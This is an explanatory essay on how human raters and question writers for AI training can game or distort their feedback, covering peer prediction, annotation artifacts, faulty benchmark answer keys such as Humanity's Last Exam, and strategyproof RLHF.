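Many raters work under conditions that make careful work difficult. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the Alphabet Workers Union, part of the Communications Workers of America, and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15. More than half of the workers whose tasks came with an estimated time said it was often too short to do the task accurately. Eighty-seven percent said they regularly received tasks they hadn't been adequately trained for. Respondents' median wage was $15 an hour for a median of 29 paid hours a week. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30 percent of workers said they were paid for that time. Someone on the median wage and hours who also waits eight hours unpaid earns less than $12 an hour overall. A union has an interest in reporting bad conditions,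 and 160 people may not be typical of the workforce, but other accounts describe similar problems.

One account comes from a communications specialist whom the Turkish news site Bianet calls Victoria. She was working on a project for a leading AI lab when the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over. The number of workers tripled, and her hours fell from twenty a week to three in her final two weeks. The marking criteria kept changing, and team leaders rarely answered questions about them. Her colleagues worried that one poorly rated task could get them removed. In April 2026, Scale AI agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims, including that it hadn't paid workers for waiting time and had misclassified them as contractors.

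Under a rule like Victoria's, a rater who needs fifteen minutes for a ten-minute task may earn nothing for it. An employer that sets that rule is paying for ten-minute judgements, whether or not it realises this, and a rater who supplies them is doing the job on the terms offered. Calling that gaming blames the wrong person, as does calling it gaming when a rater guesses what an unclear guideline means because nobody will explain it.

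The word fits better when a rater submits random choices, or passes off a chatbot's opinion as their own after agreeing not to. In both cases the employer pays for a judgement that nobody made. Poor conditions may explain this conduct, and perhaps excuse some of it, but the feedback still misleads whoever uses it. "Alice", the third worker in the New Scientist report, felt no guilt about using ChatGPT. She argued that companies that want good data should offer good contracts, instead of paying starvation wages and dropping people without warning when projects end.

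Better pay would help raters who cannot afford to be careful. It might do less for those who find the work pointless, and some of these jobs already pay well. The contractor who showed Cox a termination letter did not mention money when explaining why they had turned to AI. "I felt no joy in the work", they said, "or that I was contributing to society in any way."

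## What goes wrong when feedback is scored by agreement with others?

Employers can't afford to review every rating, because checking one properly takes about as much work as producing it. Golden questions cover only a small part of the work, and some questions, such as which of two jokes is funnier, have no answer to check against. A cheaper method is to give the same item to several people and compare their answers. If raters work separately and mostly try to answer correctly, those who often agree with the others are probably good at the job. But once agreement decides their pay, raters earn most by giving the answer they expect from others, even if they believe a different one.

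### The ESP game

The ESP game, described in von Ahn and Dabbish's *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (2004), was one of the best-known systems to score people by their agreement with others. Two strangers online looked at the same image and typed words, without seeing each other's guesses, until both had typed the same one. That word became a label for the image, for use in web searches or in descriptions for blind people. Each pair had two and a half minutes for up to 15 images and earned points for every match. Players were told to "think like each other" and were never asked to describe the image, but describing it was the easiest way to match because the image was all they had in common.

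In four months, 13,630 people produced almost 1.3 million labels. Von Ahn and Dabbish asked 15 people who hadn't played to judge six labels for each of 20 images. On average, these judges would have used 85 percent of the labels to describe the image to someone who couldn't see it, and thought only 1.7 percent had nothing to do with the image. The labels were accurate, but the first ones players agreed on were often very general, such as "man" or "picture", so the designers added taboo words. Once a pair had agreed on a word, later pairs who saw the same image could not use it and had to find something more specific.

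The designers also worried that a large group might agree to type "a" for every image. Random pairing made this difficult, and a sudden fall in the average time to a match would reveal the scheme. The server could then pair players with recordings of earlier games. These defences work against a meaningless word, but they don't stop players from typing the first obvious word that fits.

Jain and Parkes (2013), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the ESP Game*, explain why players would do that. In their model, a player can make a low effort, thinking only of the most common words that fit the image, or a high effort, drawing on all the words that fit. The player then chooses the order in which to type them. If every match earns the same points and players want to match quickly, low effort with the most common words first is an equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing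 strategy alone. This holds unless all the words are equally common. Low effort is the best choice even for a player whose partner makes a high effort and types common words first.

If players instead want to match on rare words and don't care about speed, typing the rarest words first becomes an equilibrium. High effort also becomes an equilibrium under further assumptions about points and word frequencies. Google's version of the game gave more points for more descriptive labels, but its players still produced many colours, synonyms and generic words, according to a 2008 study by Weber and colleagues that Jain and Parkes summarise. Weber's team also wrote a program that guessed the next label from the taboo words without seeing the image. For example, if "guy" is taboo, "man" is a good guess. The program matched a human player 81 percent of the time on images with at least one taboo word.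 The taboo words stopped players from repeating old labels, but also gave both players a hint they could use without studying the image.

### Two raters and a yes-or-no question

Suppose two raters each decide whether a chatbot's answers are accurate, and half of them are accurate. If the raters judge honestly, each is right 80 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Both are right on 64 percent of the answers and both are wrong on 4 percent, so they agree on 68 percent. If both say "yes" to everything without reading, they agree every time.

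Honesty is also an equilibrium here. A rater who says "yes" to everything while the other stays honest matches only half the time, and so scores lower than by being honest. Each rater therefore does best by being honest if they expect the other to be honest, and by always saying "yes" if they expect the other to do that. But both score higher when they always say "yes" than when they are honest, and it takes no work.

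When one answer is much more common than the other, a rater may score better by lying even if all the other raters are honest. Suppose that 90 percent of the chatbot's answers are accurate, and that a rater thinks they have spotted a mistake in one. Since mistakes are rare and raters are sometimes wrong, the chance that the answer is inaccurate is only 31 percent, and the chance that another honest rater will also call it inaccurate is 38 percent. The first rater therefore has a 62 percent chance of matching by calling the answer accurate, and scores best by not reporting the suspected mistake, even though the employer needs to hear about it.

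### Peer prediction

Economists and computer scientists have designed payment rules, known as peer prediction, that are meant to reward honest raters without an answer key. The name comes from a method that Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser published in 2005, which pays raters according to how well their reports predict someone else's report. In the last example, the employer would calculate in advance that an honest rater has a 38 percent chance of saying "no" if another honest rater says "no", and a 22 percent chance if the other says "yes". The employer then treats each report as a forecast and scores it with a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives forecasters their best average score when they state what they believe.

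One such rule gives 1 point minus the square of the forecast's error. The rater who has spotted a possible mistake believes that the chance of another "no" is 38 percent, so saying "no" earns about 0.76 points on average and saying "yes" earns about 0.73. The difference is small, but the employer can make it large enough to matter by multiplying all the payments.

This method requires the employer to know how common accurate answers are and how reliable the raters are. Raters are also still tempted to say "yes" to everything, because if they all do so, each earns about 0.95 points per item, compared with an average of 0.81 if they are all honest. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016) note in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* that this problem is common, as honesty is an equilibrium under peer prediction but typically not the best-paid one.

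Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, does not require the employer to know these figures. Raters give their own answer and predict how many others will give each answer. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than the group predicted. People who hold an opinion tend to give higher estimates of how common it is than other people do, so raters have reason to think the group will underestimate how common their own answer is. Honesty is then the equilibrium that pays raters the most, but this is guaranteed only as the number of raters per item grows without limit. That is rarely practical, because the employer has to pay for every rating.

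*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) proposes a scoring method that needs only a few raters per item, provided that each rates several items. A rater gets 1 point for matching a second rater on an item. The employer then uses the two raters' answers to different items to estimate how often they would match if their answers had nothing to do with the item, and subtracts that rate. Two raters who always say "yes" match every time, whether on the same item or on different ones, so they earn 1 − 1 = 0. Two who toss coins match half the time in both cases, so they earn 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 on average. If half the chatbot's answers are accurate, honest raters match 68 percent of the time on the same item and 50 percent of the time on different ones, so they earn 0.18 on average.

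Employers can also use this score to pay raters for effort. If judging an item carefully takes $1 of a rater's time, the employer has to pay at least $5.56 per point, since 0.18 × $5.56 is $1. If 90 percent of the chatbot's answers are accurate, honest raters earn only about 0.06 points per item, and the price rises to about $15 per point. The average payment is still $1, but individual payments depend more on luck, because a rater can gain or lose up to one point on a single item. Shnayder and Parkes, in *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, connect this kind of variability with fairness and with how participants learn.

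Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that, under their rule, raters earn the most in the equilibrium where they make a full effort and report honestly. The proof assumes that a rater who makes no effort knows nothing about the item and can only guess or give a fixed answer.

### Raters who share a cheap signal

A rater can learn something about most items at a glance. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) gives the example of students grading each other's essays, who can see an essay's length, formatting and grammatical mistakes without following its argument. A rater comparing two chatbot answers can likewise see which is longer. Many raters can easily use such features in place of judgement.

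Suppose that two raters always choose the longer answer, and that it appears first half the time. Their choices always match on the same item but match only half the time on different items, so Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule gives them a score of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, almost three times the honest raters' score. Even raters who never made a mistake would score only 0.5, and they would have to read and compare the answers to do it.

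Raters can fall into the habit of judging by length without talking to each other. If length is unrelated to quality, a rater who judges by length while everyone else is honest scores zero on average, so honesty is still an equilibrium. But once more than about 26 percent of the other raters judge by length, doing the same scores higher than honest judgement, even before counting the effort saved.

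Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that a better formula can't remove the problem in general. Their result covers any rule that uses only the raters' reports, works for three or more raters, and needs no advance knowledge of how the reports will be distributed. If a signal that takes no effort to observe produces the same pattern of matches as careful judgement, any such rule has to reward both equally, because the reports look the same. Every rater is then better off using the effortless signal. The proof shows that such a case exists for every rule of this kind, but not that every rating job has one.

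Contractors could also use a chatbot's verdict as a shared signal. If they secretly asked the same chatbot, and it always gave them the same verdict and favoured each option equally often, they would earn 0.5. The employer would then pay them more than it pays raters who formed their own opinions.

One remedy is to have a trusted evaluator check some of the work. Dasgupta and Ghosh thought random checks too wasteful at scale and preferred comparisons between raters. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They propose paying raters for agreement with the trusted evaluator on the items it checks, and a fixed amount on the rest. For every peer prediction rule they examine, they prove that using it on the unchecked items never reduces the number of checks required and may increase it. With fixed pay, the checks only have to make careful work worthwhile for a rater,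 whatever the others do. With peer prediction, they also have to make up for what a rater loses by disagreeing with the others. But the analysis assumes that rewards cost the employer nothing, so it applies to grades but not to wages.

### Do these rules improve real answers?

Few experiments have tested the rules on people, and the results are mixed. In 2011, Shaw, Horton and Chen tried several social and financial incentives, including one that used a description of the truth serum, on online workers analysing written content. Workers gave more accurate answers when they had to think about how their peers would respond and money was at stake. They may simply have thought harder about the task, and the experiment doesn't show whether they would have found a way to coordinate if they had done the job for months.

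John, Loewenstein and Prelec used the Bayesian truth serum in an anonymous survey of psychologists about questionable research practices, published in 2012. Psychologists in the truth serum group admitted to more of these practices than those in a control group did. People seldom confess to misconduct they didn't commit, so the extra admissions probably reflect more honesty, but nobody could check them.

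Gao, Mao and colleagues ran what they describe as the first controlled experiment on which equilibrium people choose (*Trick or Treat*, 2014). They recruited over 3,000 people online, most of whom played in groups of three or four for 20 or 30 rounds. In each round, players secretly received one of two kinds of sweet from a house that gave them out in unequal proportions. They then told a clown which kind they had, and the clown paid them according to everyone's claims. Under one example payment rule, honest players earn an average of $0.91, while players who all claim the same sweet earn $1.20 or $1.50, depending on the sweet.

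When coordinating paid better than honesty, most players learned to coordinate on uninformative answers. The researchers then tried payment rules under which giving identical answers was no longer an equilibrium or paid less than honesty. Players stopped giving identical answers but still did not become honest. Most players told the truth consistently without peer prediction, so the payment rules had made people less honest.

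The experiment made coordination easier than it would be for most paid raters. Players met the same few people in every round and saw a summary of their earlier claims, and the instructions said false claims were acceptable. But players learned which sweet they had without doing any work, while raters have to work to form an honest judgement, so raters may be more tempted to agree without judging. For the same reason, the fact that players were honest without peer prediction doesn't show that raters on flat pay would work carefully.

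Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) propose using peer prediction to evaluate and train language models on difficult tasks that people can't supervise well. The objection about low-effort signals could apply there too, since models trained on similar data may share habits that have nothing to do with the right answer.

### What high agreement shows

Researchers commonly report rater agreement as evidence that their data are good. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) explains that agreement can show that raters apply a scheme consistently (reliability), but not that the scheme captures what it should (validity). A common measure is Cohen's kappa, κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ), where Pₒ is the share of items on which two raters agree and Pₑ is the share expected by chance. The numerator is essentially Dasgupta and Ghosh's score, so kappa has the same weakness. The honest raters in the example get a kappa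 of 0.18/0.5 = 0.36, which is only "fair" on a widely used scale, while the raters who always choose the longer answer get a perfect 1.

Agreement is better evidence of accuracy when raters' mistakes are independent. An employer who knows that two raters are equally accurate, better than chance and independent can infer an accuracy of 80 percent from a match rate of 68 percent. If the raters rely on the same easy cue, the calculation fails, and raters who always match could have any accuracy. Disagreement supports a firmer conclusion when each item has one right answer. If two raters differ on 32 percent of the items, at least one of them must be wrong on 16 percent or more.

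James notes that oversimplified or biased guidelines can also produce high agreement, as can tight deadlines, by encouraging superficial judgements. Experts with similar backgrounds may agree because they share biases. Low agreement may mean that an item is ambiguous or that people see it differently. James cites research that found large differences between countries in how people label hate speech in English. Paying those raters for agreement would give some of them a reason to report the majority's view instead of their own.

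James therefore recommends that researchers report evidence of validity alongside agreement, such as examples of ambiguous cases or comparisons with an outside reference. Von Ahn and Dabbish did something similar when they showed the ESP game's labels to people who hadn't played it and had no points to gain by agreeing with anyone.

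## What goes wrong when contributors are paid to write examples or to defeat the model?

Instead of judging material, some feedback providers write examples for a model to learn from, or test questions meant to expose what it can't do. Employers can score them by how many examples reviewers accept per hour, or by how many of their questions the model gets wrong. A writer can raise the first score by repeating a formula that reviewers always accept. The second score also rises when a question is ambiguous, obscure or marked with the wrong answer.

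### Accepted examples per hour

Much of the evidence on paying people to write examples comes from natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second must be true given the first, might be true, or can't be true. To build two large datasets, SNLI (2015) and MultiNLI (2018), researchers showed crowd workers a sentence and asked them to write three more, one for each label.

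In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier to guess the label from the worker's sentence alone, without the other sentence that the label depended on. The classifier was right 67 percent of the time on SNLI and about 53 percent on MultiNLI, compared with about 35 percent for always choosing the most common label.

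The guesses worked because many writers used the same few tricks. For a sentence that must be true, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal", or deleted words. For one that might be true, they added a reason or an adjective. For one that can't be true, they used words like "nobody" and "no", or wrote that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. The word "cat" was also a clue that a sentence was false, probably because so many of the photo captions described dogs.

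Gururangan and colleagues suggest that workers used these tricks to write quickly. But the SNLI instructions included a sample answer, "There are animals outdoors", that used some of the same tricks, and a worker who imitates it isn't gaming anything. Either way, each example is correct, so a reviewer who checks them one at a time has no reason to reject them. An example's usefulness depends on what else is in the dataset. The thousandth contradiction about someone sleeping teaches a model little except to associate "sleeping" with the contradiction label, but the writer earns as much for it as for the first.

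These shortcuts also made models look better than they were. The best of three leading models scored 86.5 percent on the SNLI test overall, with 93.4 percent on the examples that the simple classifier had guessed correctly and 72.7 percent on the others. The problem extended beyond these two datasets. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) cites work by Poliak and colleagues in which models that saw only the second sentence did better than always guessing the most common label on six of ten datasets.

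### The habits of individual writers

Dataset builders often recruit a small group of good writers to write most of the examples. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) tested what models learn from such data. They used BERT, a language model from Google, and three datasets that recorded who wrote each example: MultiNLI and two sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA.

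Telling the model who wrote an example raised its accuracy by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, although the gain on CommonsenseQA could have been due to chance. The model could also often identify the most productive writers from their text. One person had written 24 percent of OpenBookQA, and the model recognised that person's questions with an F1 score of 0.8 (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect).

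Geva and colleagues then tested the model on writers whose work it had not seen in training. On OpenBookQA, accuracy fell for all five groups of new writers, by 12 to 23 points compared with a random split of the same data. On CommonsenseQA and MultiNLI, it fell in only about half the cases. The new writers might have written harder questions, so the researchers moved some of the most productive writers' examples from the test set to the training data. Accuracy on those writers' remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, which suggests that it had been lower because the model hadn't learned their habits, not because their questions were harder. On MultiNLI, which has 380 writers and over 400,000 examples, accuracy barely changed.

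Everyone has habits of phrasing, so writers can repeat patterns without trying to game the system. But paying per accepted example rewards them for sticking to a pattern that works, and dataset builders who keep only their fastest writers get more of those patterns.

The shortcuts are hard to remove afterwards. If a builder deletes every contradiction that contains "no", the word becomes a sign that a sentence is not a contradiction. Researchers therefore looked for changes to the writing process. Gururangan and colleagues suggested software that flags overused tricks, and Geva and colleagues advised using different writers for the training and test sets. *HypoNLI* (2020) lists more varied wording, automatic filtering and several rounds of annotation as possible remedies.

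Some dataset builders asked people to write examples that a model would get wrong, an approach called adversarial data collection. Writers earn no credit for using a trick the model has already learned, because the model gets the example right. In *Adversarial NLI* (2019), a dataset collected this way, models that saw only the second sentence did poorly.

### Why a wrong answer also defeats the model

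Every question comes with an answer key, the answer its writer marked as correct. If the key is wrong, a model that answers correctly appears to fail.

Suppose writers submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong answer key, and the model correctly answers 90 percent of the other 950. It fails 95 sound questions, and it appears to fail almost all of the 50 faulty ones, because it would have to make the same mistake as the writer to match the key. If a builder keeps only the questions the model appears to fail, about 145 are kept and 34 percent of them are faulty, compared with 5 percent of those submitted. The share is higher with a better model. If the model correctly answers 98 percent of the sound questions, only 19 of those are kept, and 72 percent of the kept questions are faulty.

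If a share e of the submitted questions have wrong answer keys and the model answers a share a of the sound ones correctly, then after filtering out the questions the model gets right, the faulty share is about e/(e + (1 − e)(1 − a)). Filtering can raise the faulty share even if nobody cheats. Writers should recheck the key when a strong model disagrees with them, but a bonus for beating the model gives them a reason not to.

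### A game of beating the AI

*CommonsenseQA 2.0* (Talmor, Yoran and colleagues, 2022) turned adversarial collection into a game for paid crowd workers. A player wrote a yes-or-no question, saw the AI's answer and marked it right or wrong. Beating the AI earned the player 5 points, plus 4 for each of two suggested phrases used in the question. If the AI was right, the player got 3 points. Players received $4.40 for every 300 points, so a win with both phrases was worth about 19 cents and a loss about 4 cents.

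Other players then answered the question without seeing the writer's answer, and a statistical model combined their verdicts. The writer lost 3 points if the combined verdict rejected the question and 2 if it gave a different answer. The 2-point deduction was meant to stop players from falsely claiming a win, but it looks too small. On a question with both phrases, a false claim earned 13 points and an honest one earned 3. If the game deducted only the 2 points and let the player keep the 13, a player who was caught every time still earned 8 points more per question than an honest one.

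Talmor and colleagues therefore relied heavily on discarding questions. They dropped all the work of players who did badly at checking others' questions or had 30 percent or more of their own thrown out. They also removed 421 questions that closely matched text from a Google search, because players could beat the AI by looking up obscure facts such as "Lobsters taste with their feet". They kept 14,343 of 144,682 questions. About a quarter of the questions in a sample they analysed still depended on obscure facts, although the dataset was supposed to test common sense.

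Small changes to the feedback seem to have altered what players wrote. The designers added a chart showing how often each player beat the AI, how many of their questions passed the checks, and how accurately they checked other people's questions. Anything above 30 percent appeared in green. The average rate of beating the AI rose from 26.8 percent in the ten days before the change to 35 percent in the ten days after. There was no control group, and a higher rate of beating the AI can come from harder questions or from worse ones.

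The designers also began sending players daily notices of questions that the checks had rejected or corrected, and introduced the 3-point penalty. Agreement between writers and checkers rose by 4.8 percentage points, but the questions became easier. A strong model that had played no part in the game answered almost 70 percent of them correctly, up from 66 percent. Talmor and colleagues think players had become wary of questions that might be too hard for the checkers. Fewer wrong answer keys could also explain some of the rise in accuracy.

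### Humanity's Last Exam

The same problem is harder to control when few people can check the answers. In 2025, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 public questions at the limits of expert knowledge for comparing AI models. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, describe a $500,000 prize pool, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper, and contributors with more accepted questions were listed higher.

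Before submitting a question, contributors had to test it on several leading models. If the question had a short exact answer, every model had to get it wrong. If it was multiple-choice, one model could get it right, since it might have guessed. Of more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 passed and went to human reviewers with graduate degrees. If 3 percent of the attempts had a wrong answer key and all of those passed, they would have made up 16 percent of the questions the reviewers received. The reviewers would have had trouble catching them, because the organisers did not expect them to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes.

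In July 2025, FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for science, published an audit of the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Using human review and AI analysis, it found that about 29 percent had answers that published research contradicted or showed to be misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions it had vetted.

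The organisers then commissioned their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, which found that experts disagreed with about 18 percent of the answers. For the whole public set, they estimated 15.4 percent. They argued that FutureHouse's figure was higher partly because of its method. In their own review, counting every question that even one expert disputed would have raised the figure from 18 to 25 percent. They also pointed out that some answers came from contributors' own experiments, so a literature search might not confirm them.

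That is a fair objection to an audit based on published research, but it also means reviewers had to take some answers largely on trust from people who stood to gain if the question was accepted. Experts who dispute an answer can be mistaken too, so neither figure is strictly an error rate. The audits also counted doubtful answers without establishing whether any were deliberate, and the filter would have concentrated honest mistakes just as effectively.

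After the release, the organisers had already paid people to report errors and had students solve a sample of the questions in full. They later announced HLE-Rolling, a version they would keep correcting. Researchers at Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the Qwen models, reviewed all 2,500 questions (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *HLE-Verified*). They accepted 668 as they stood, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Not every revised question had a wrong answer, but where the original question or answer contained an error, correcting it raised the average accuracy of eight leading models by 30 to 40 percentage points. Some of that gain could come from the method, since the team used AI models to help find and repair errors, although human experts made the final decisions.

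Faulty answer keys matter more as models improve. The best models scored about 8 percent when the exam was finalised, and Gemini 3 Pro reached 38.3 percent a year later, according to QMUL's article *Søren Riis and Marc Roth are joint winners of Humanity's Last Exam*. Even a model that answered every question correctly would lose marks wherever the key was wrong, so at the top of the scale, a higher score might only mean that a model shares more of the question writers' mistakes.

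### When writing against a model helps

Paying people to defeat a model can still produce better training data than paying them just to write. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) compared the two over 20 rounds of collecting data for natural language inference. Crowd workers wrote sentences about ten short passages. Some saw no model, some wrote against a model that stayed the same, and some wrote against one that researchers retrained after every round. Each group produced 11,000 sentences.

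Writers who wrote against a model got a bonus only if their sentence fooled it and passed a check. At least three other workers labelled each sentence without seeing the writer's label. If they didn't all agree, two more workers labelled it, and it stayed only if four of the five agreed. The check removed 37 percent of the sentences written against the retrained model, compared with 30 percent of the ordinary ones.

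The researchers then trained a model on each set and tested it on about 1,000 examples that they and other specialists had written without trying to fool a model. Ordinary data gave the best results for the first four rounds, but adding more of it soon stopped helping much. By round 20, the model trained on data from the retrained-model condition made 26 percent fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data, even though it had fewer examples. The adversarial sentences were more varied and contained fewer shortcuts. Retraining probably contributed to this, because a trick that worked in one round was less likely to work in the next. Workers fooled the unchanging model at a fairly steady rate, while the retrained one became harder to fool.

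A shorter effort may bring little benefit. Wallace and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Kaushik and colleagues in which a single round of adversarial data improved accuracy only on other adversarial questions. *Adversarial NLI* reports a more favourable result, in which Facebook's RoBERTa model, trained on about 163,000 adversarial examples, did as well on MultiNLI as BERT trained on 943,000 ordinary ones. But RoBERTa is the stronger model, so this doesn't show how much the data helped.

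The 20-round experiment was also small, with only ten passages, and it used models far weaker than today's. Its examples were easy to check because any careful reader could compare a sentence with a short passage. Questions that defeat a stronger model may need several experts to check, and a larger share of them are likely to have wrong answer keys.

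## What if a provider misreports in order to steer the model?

Some feedback providers care how the finished model behaves. A doctor who rates medical answers may want a chatbot to recommend fewer drugs, and a sales department may want the company's chatbot to be pushier than the lawyers would like. Such people may misreport their opinions, for instance by giving extreme ratings to pull the average their way. They benefit from changing the model itself, so the temptation exists even if they are paid a flat rate or not paid at all.

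### A model of strategic raters

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, consider k raters who want different things from the same system. Each answer has a list of features, φ, such as how clear or funny it is, and each rater has a list of weights, θ, for how much they care about each one. An answer's value to a rater is the weighted sum θ·φ.

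The system infers the raters' weights from their choices between pairs of answers. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, a rater who values two answers at r(A) and r(B) picks A with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is again the logistic function. If A is worth 1 more than B, the rater picks A 73 percent of the time. If A is worth 10 more, the rater picks B only about once in 22,000 comparisons. The system therefore treats consistent choices as a sign of strong preference, so a rater can exaggerate a preference by never choosing against it.

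The system's goal is to maximise the average value of its answers to the raters. A training method is strategyproof if no rater can expect to get a better model, judged by their own true weights, by answering as if they had different weights. This must hold whatever the other raters do.

Kleine Buening and colleagues show that raters can gain by misreporting their preferences under two existing methods for combining diverse preferences. Suppose one rater cares only about clarity and another only about humour, each with a weight of 1. Answer A scores 0.5 on both features, while B scores 0.75 on clarity and 0 on humour. A has the higher total value, 1 against 0.75. But if the first rater pretends to dislike humour as much as they like clarity, A's reported total falls to 0.5, below B's 0.75, and a method that maximises the total will choose B. The first rater gains 0.25 and the second loses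 0.5.

### Exaggerating a feature nobody cares about

The damage can be much greater. Suppose ten raters are choosing between two styles of answer, and the system accepts no weight above 10. Nine raters care only about clarity and the tenth only about humour, and each gives that quality a weight of 1. Nobody cares about bullet points.

| Style | Clarity | Humour | Bullet points | True total value | Total after the tenth rater lies |
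|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| B | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 10 |

The tenth rater prefers style B because it is slightly funnier. To get B chosen, they hide their interest in humour and always pick the answer with bullet points. Exaggerating their love of humour would not be enough, since even a weight of 10 on humour would raise B's total only to 1. The system instead infers a weight of 10 on bullet points and chooses B. The true total falls from 9 to 0.1, and the tenth rater gains only 0.1.

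The trick works because the other nine don't care about bullet points. They choose at random between answers that differ only in that respect, so their feedback doesn't offset the lie. The trick also depends on their preferences being mild. If each gave clarity a weight of 2, A would score 18 and the lie would fail. Kleine Buening and colleagues use a similar case to prove that a single strategic rater can destroy almost all of the value the model could have had.

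The system in this example estimates each rater's weights separately, whereas ordinary RLHF pools everyone's comparisons. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that pooled training is strategyproof if honest raters always pick the answer they prefer, which leaves no room to exaggerate. Each rater then has one vote on each question, and the model chooses between two options in proportion to the votes, so voting against one's own preference can only make the model choose the preferred answer less often. The proof also assumes that the model gets the same mix of questions in use as in training.

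Raters can still have a reason to lie if the developer trains the model to give only the highest-scoring of several answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites work by Siththaranjan and colleagues in which RLHF acts like a Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option a point for every rival it beats in each voter's ranking. Suppose three of five raters rank the answers A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, A, C. A wins 8 points to 7. If the two raters who prefer B falsely rank A last, B wins 7 points to 6.

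### Why honesty has a price

In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when at least three options can win, the only deterministic voting rule that is strategyproof, meaning that no voter can gain by lying, is a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter's favourite always wins. Kleine Buening and colleagues apply this theorem to RLHF by turning elections into training problems. Each candidate becomes an answer with a feature that no other answer has, and each voter becomes a rater whose weights on those features follow the voter's ranking. A strategyproof training method would then give a strategyproof voting rule, so on these problems it must either always choose one fixed rater's favourite answer or only ever choose between two fixed answers. A later theorem of Gibbard's shows that a strategyproof method that chooses at random can only be a mixture of these two kinds of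 rule.

None of these rules is good at finding compromises. Suppose each of ten raters has a favourite answer that is worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else, and they all have the same second choice, worth 0.99 to each of them. The second choice has a total value of 9.9, but choosing one rater's favourite gives a total of only 1. To find the compromise, a method has to use what raters report about their second choices, and a rater can sometimes gain by hiding how much they like theirs.

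As the value of the second choice approaches 1, the compromise's average value per rater also approaches 1, while obeying one rater yields an average of 1/k. Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method loses at least (k − 1)/k of value per rater and achieves at most 1/k of the best possible result. With two raters, it loses at least 0.5 and achieves at most half of the best result. With ten, it loses at least 0.9 and achieves at most a tenth. More data doesn't help, because the loss remains even with exact information about what each rater reported.

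Real disagreements may be much less damaging than the worst case in theory. Wojtowicz and colleagues study random dictatorship, which picks a rater at random and does what that rater wants. It is strategyproof because a rater's report matters only if that rater is picked, and the system then follows it. In theory, random dictatorship can lose nearly all the value, for instance when a small group feels very strongly about something that most people mildly oppose. But when they applied it to people's recorded choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, it lost only a limited share. This result depends on how well a short list of features captures what those people wanted.

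### A median of cautious estimates

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose replacing the average with a median. For each feature, the system sorts the raters' weights and uses the middle one. A rater whose weight is above the median can't raise it by exaggerating. They can move it only by reporting a weight below it, which pushes the median further from what they want. In the bullet-point example, the median weight is 1 for clarity and 0 for the other two features, so the system chooses style A despite the lie.

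Each rater makes only a limited number of comparisons, so the system estimates a range of plausible weights for each rater. It then scores every possible model using the medians within those ranges that are least favourable to that model, and chooses the model with the highest score. Because the estimates contain errors, a rater may still gain a little by lying. The most they can gain shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per rater, so four times as many comparisons roughly halves it. Raters may also exaggerate preferences they really hold, but Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that this doesn't weaken their guarantee on the quality of the result.

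This method gets around the impossibility result by making extra assumptions:

- The developer knows which features matter, and each rater's preferences are a weighted sum of them.
- The model can change each feature without affecting the others. This is hard to do with brevity and thoroughness, for example.
- Each rater's comparisons cover the full range of ways the model could behave, because a lie could otherwise push it towards behaviour on which there is little data.
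- There are many raters, and many comparisons from each.

The last requirement could be hard to meet. Ignoring constants and the effect of coverage, the loss is guaranteed to be at most about √(d/k) + k√(d/n). With 100 raters (k) and 10 features (d), the second term falls to 0.1 only when each rater has made 10 million comparisons (n). This is an upper limit, so the method might do much better in practice.

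The first term shrinks as raters are added only if the median approaches the average, which doesn't happen when preferences are lopsided. Suppose 60 of 100 raters give jokes a weight of 1 and the other 40 give them a weight of −3. The median is 1, so the system adds jokes, even though the average is −0.6. Using the median protects against a few raters who exaggerate, but it also ignores how strongly honest raters feel.

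Even honest raters may not represent society. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a model trained on pooled ratings from an unrepresentative group of contractors doesn't follow society's preferences.

### Charging for influence

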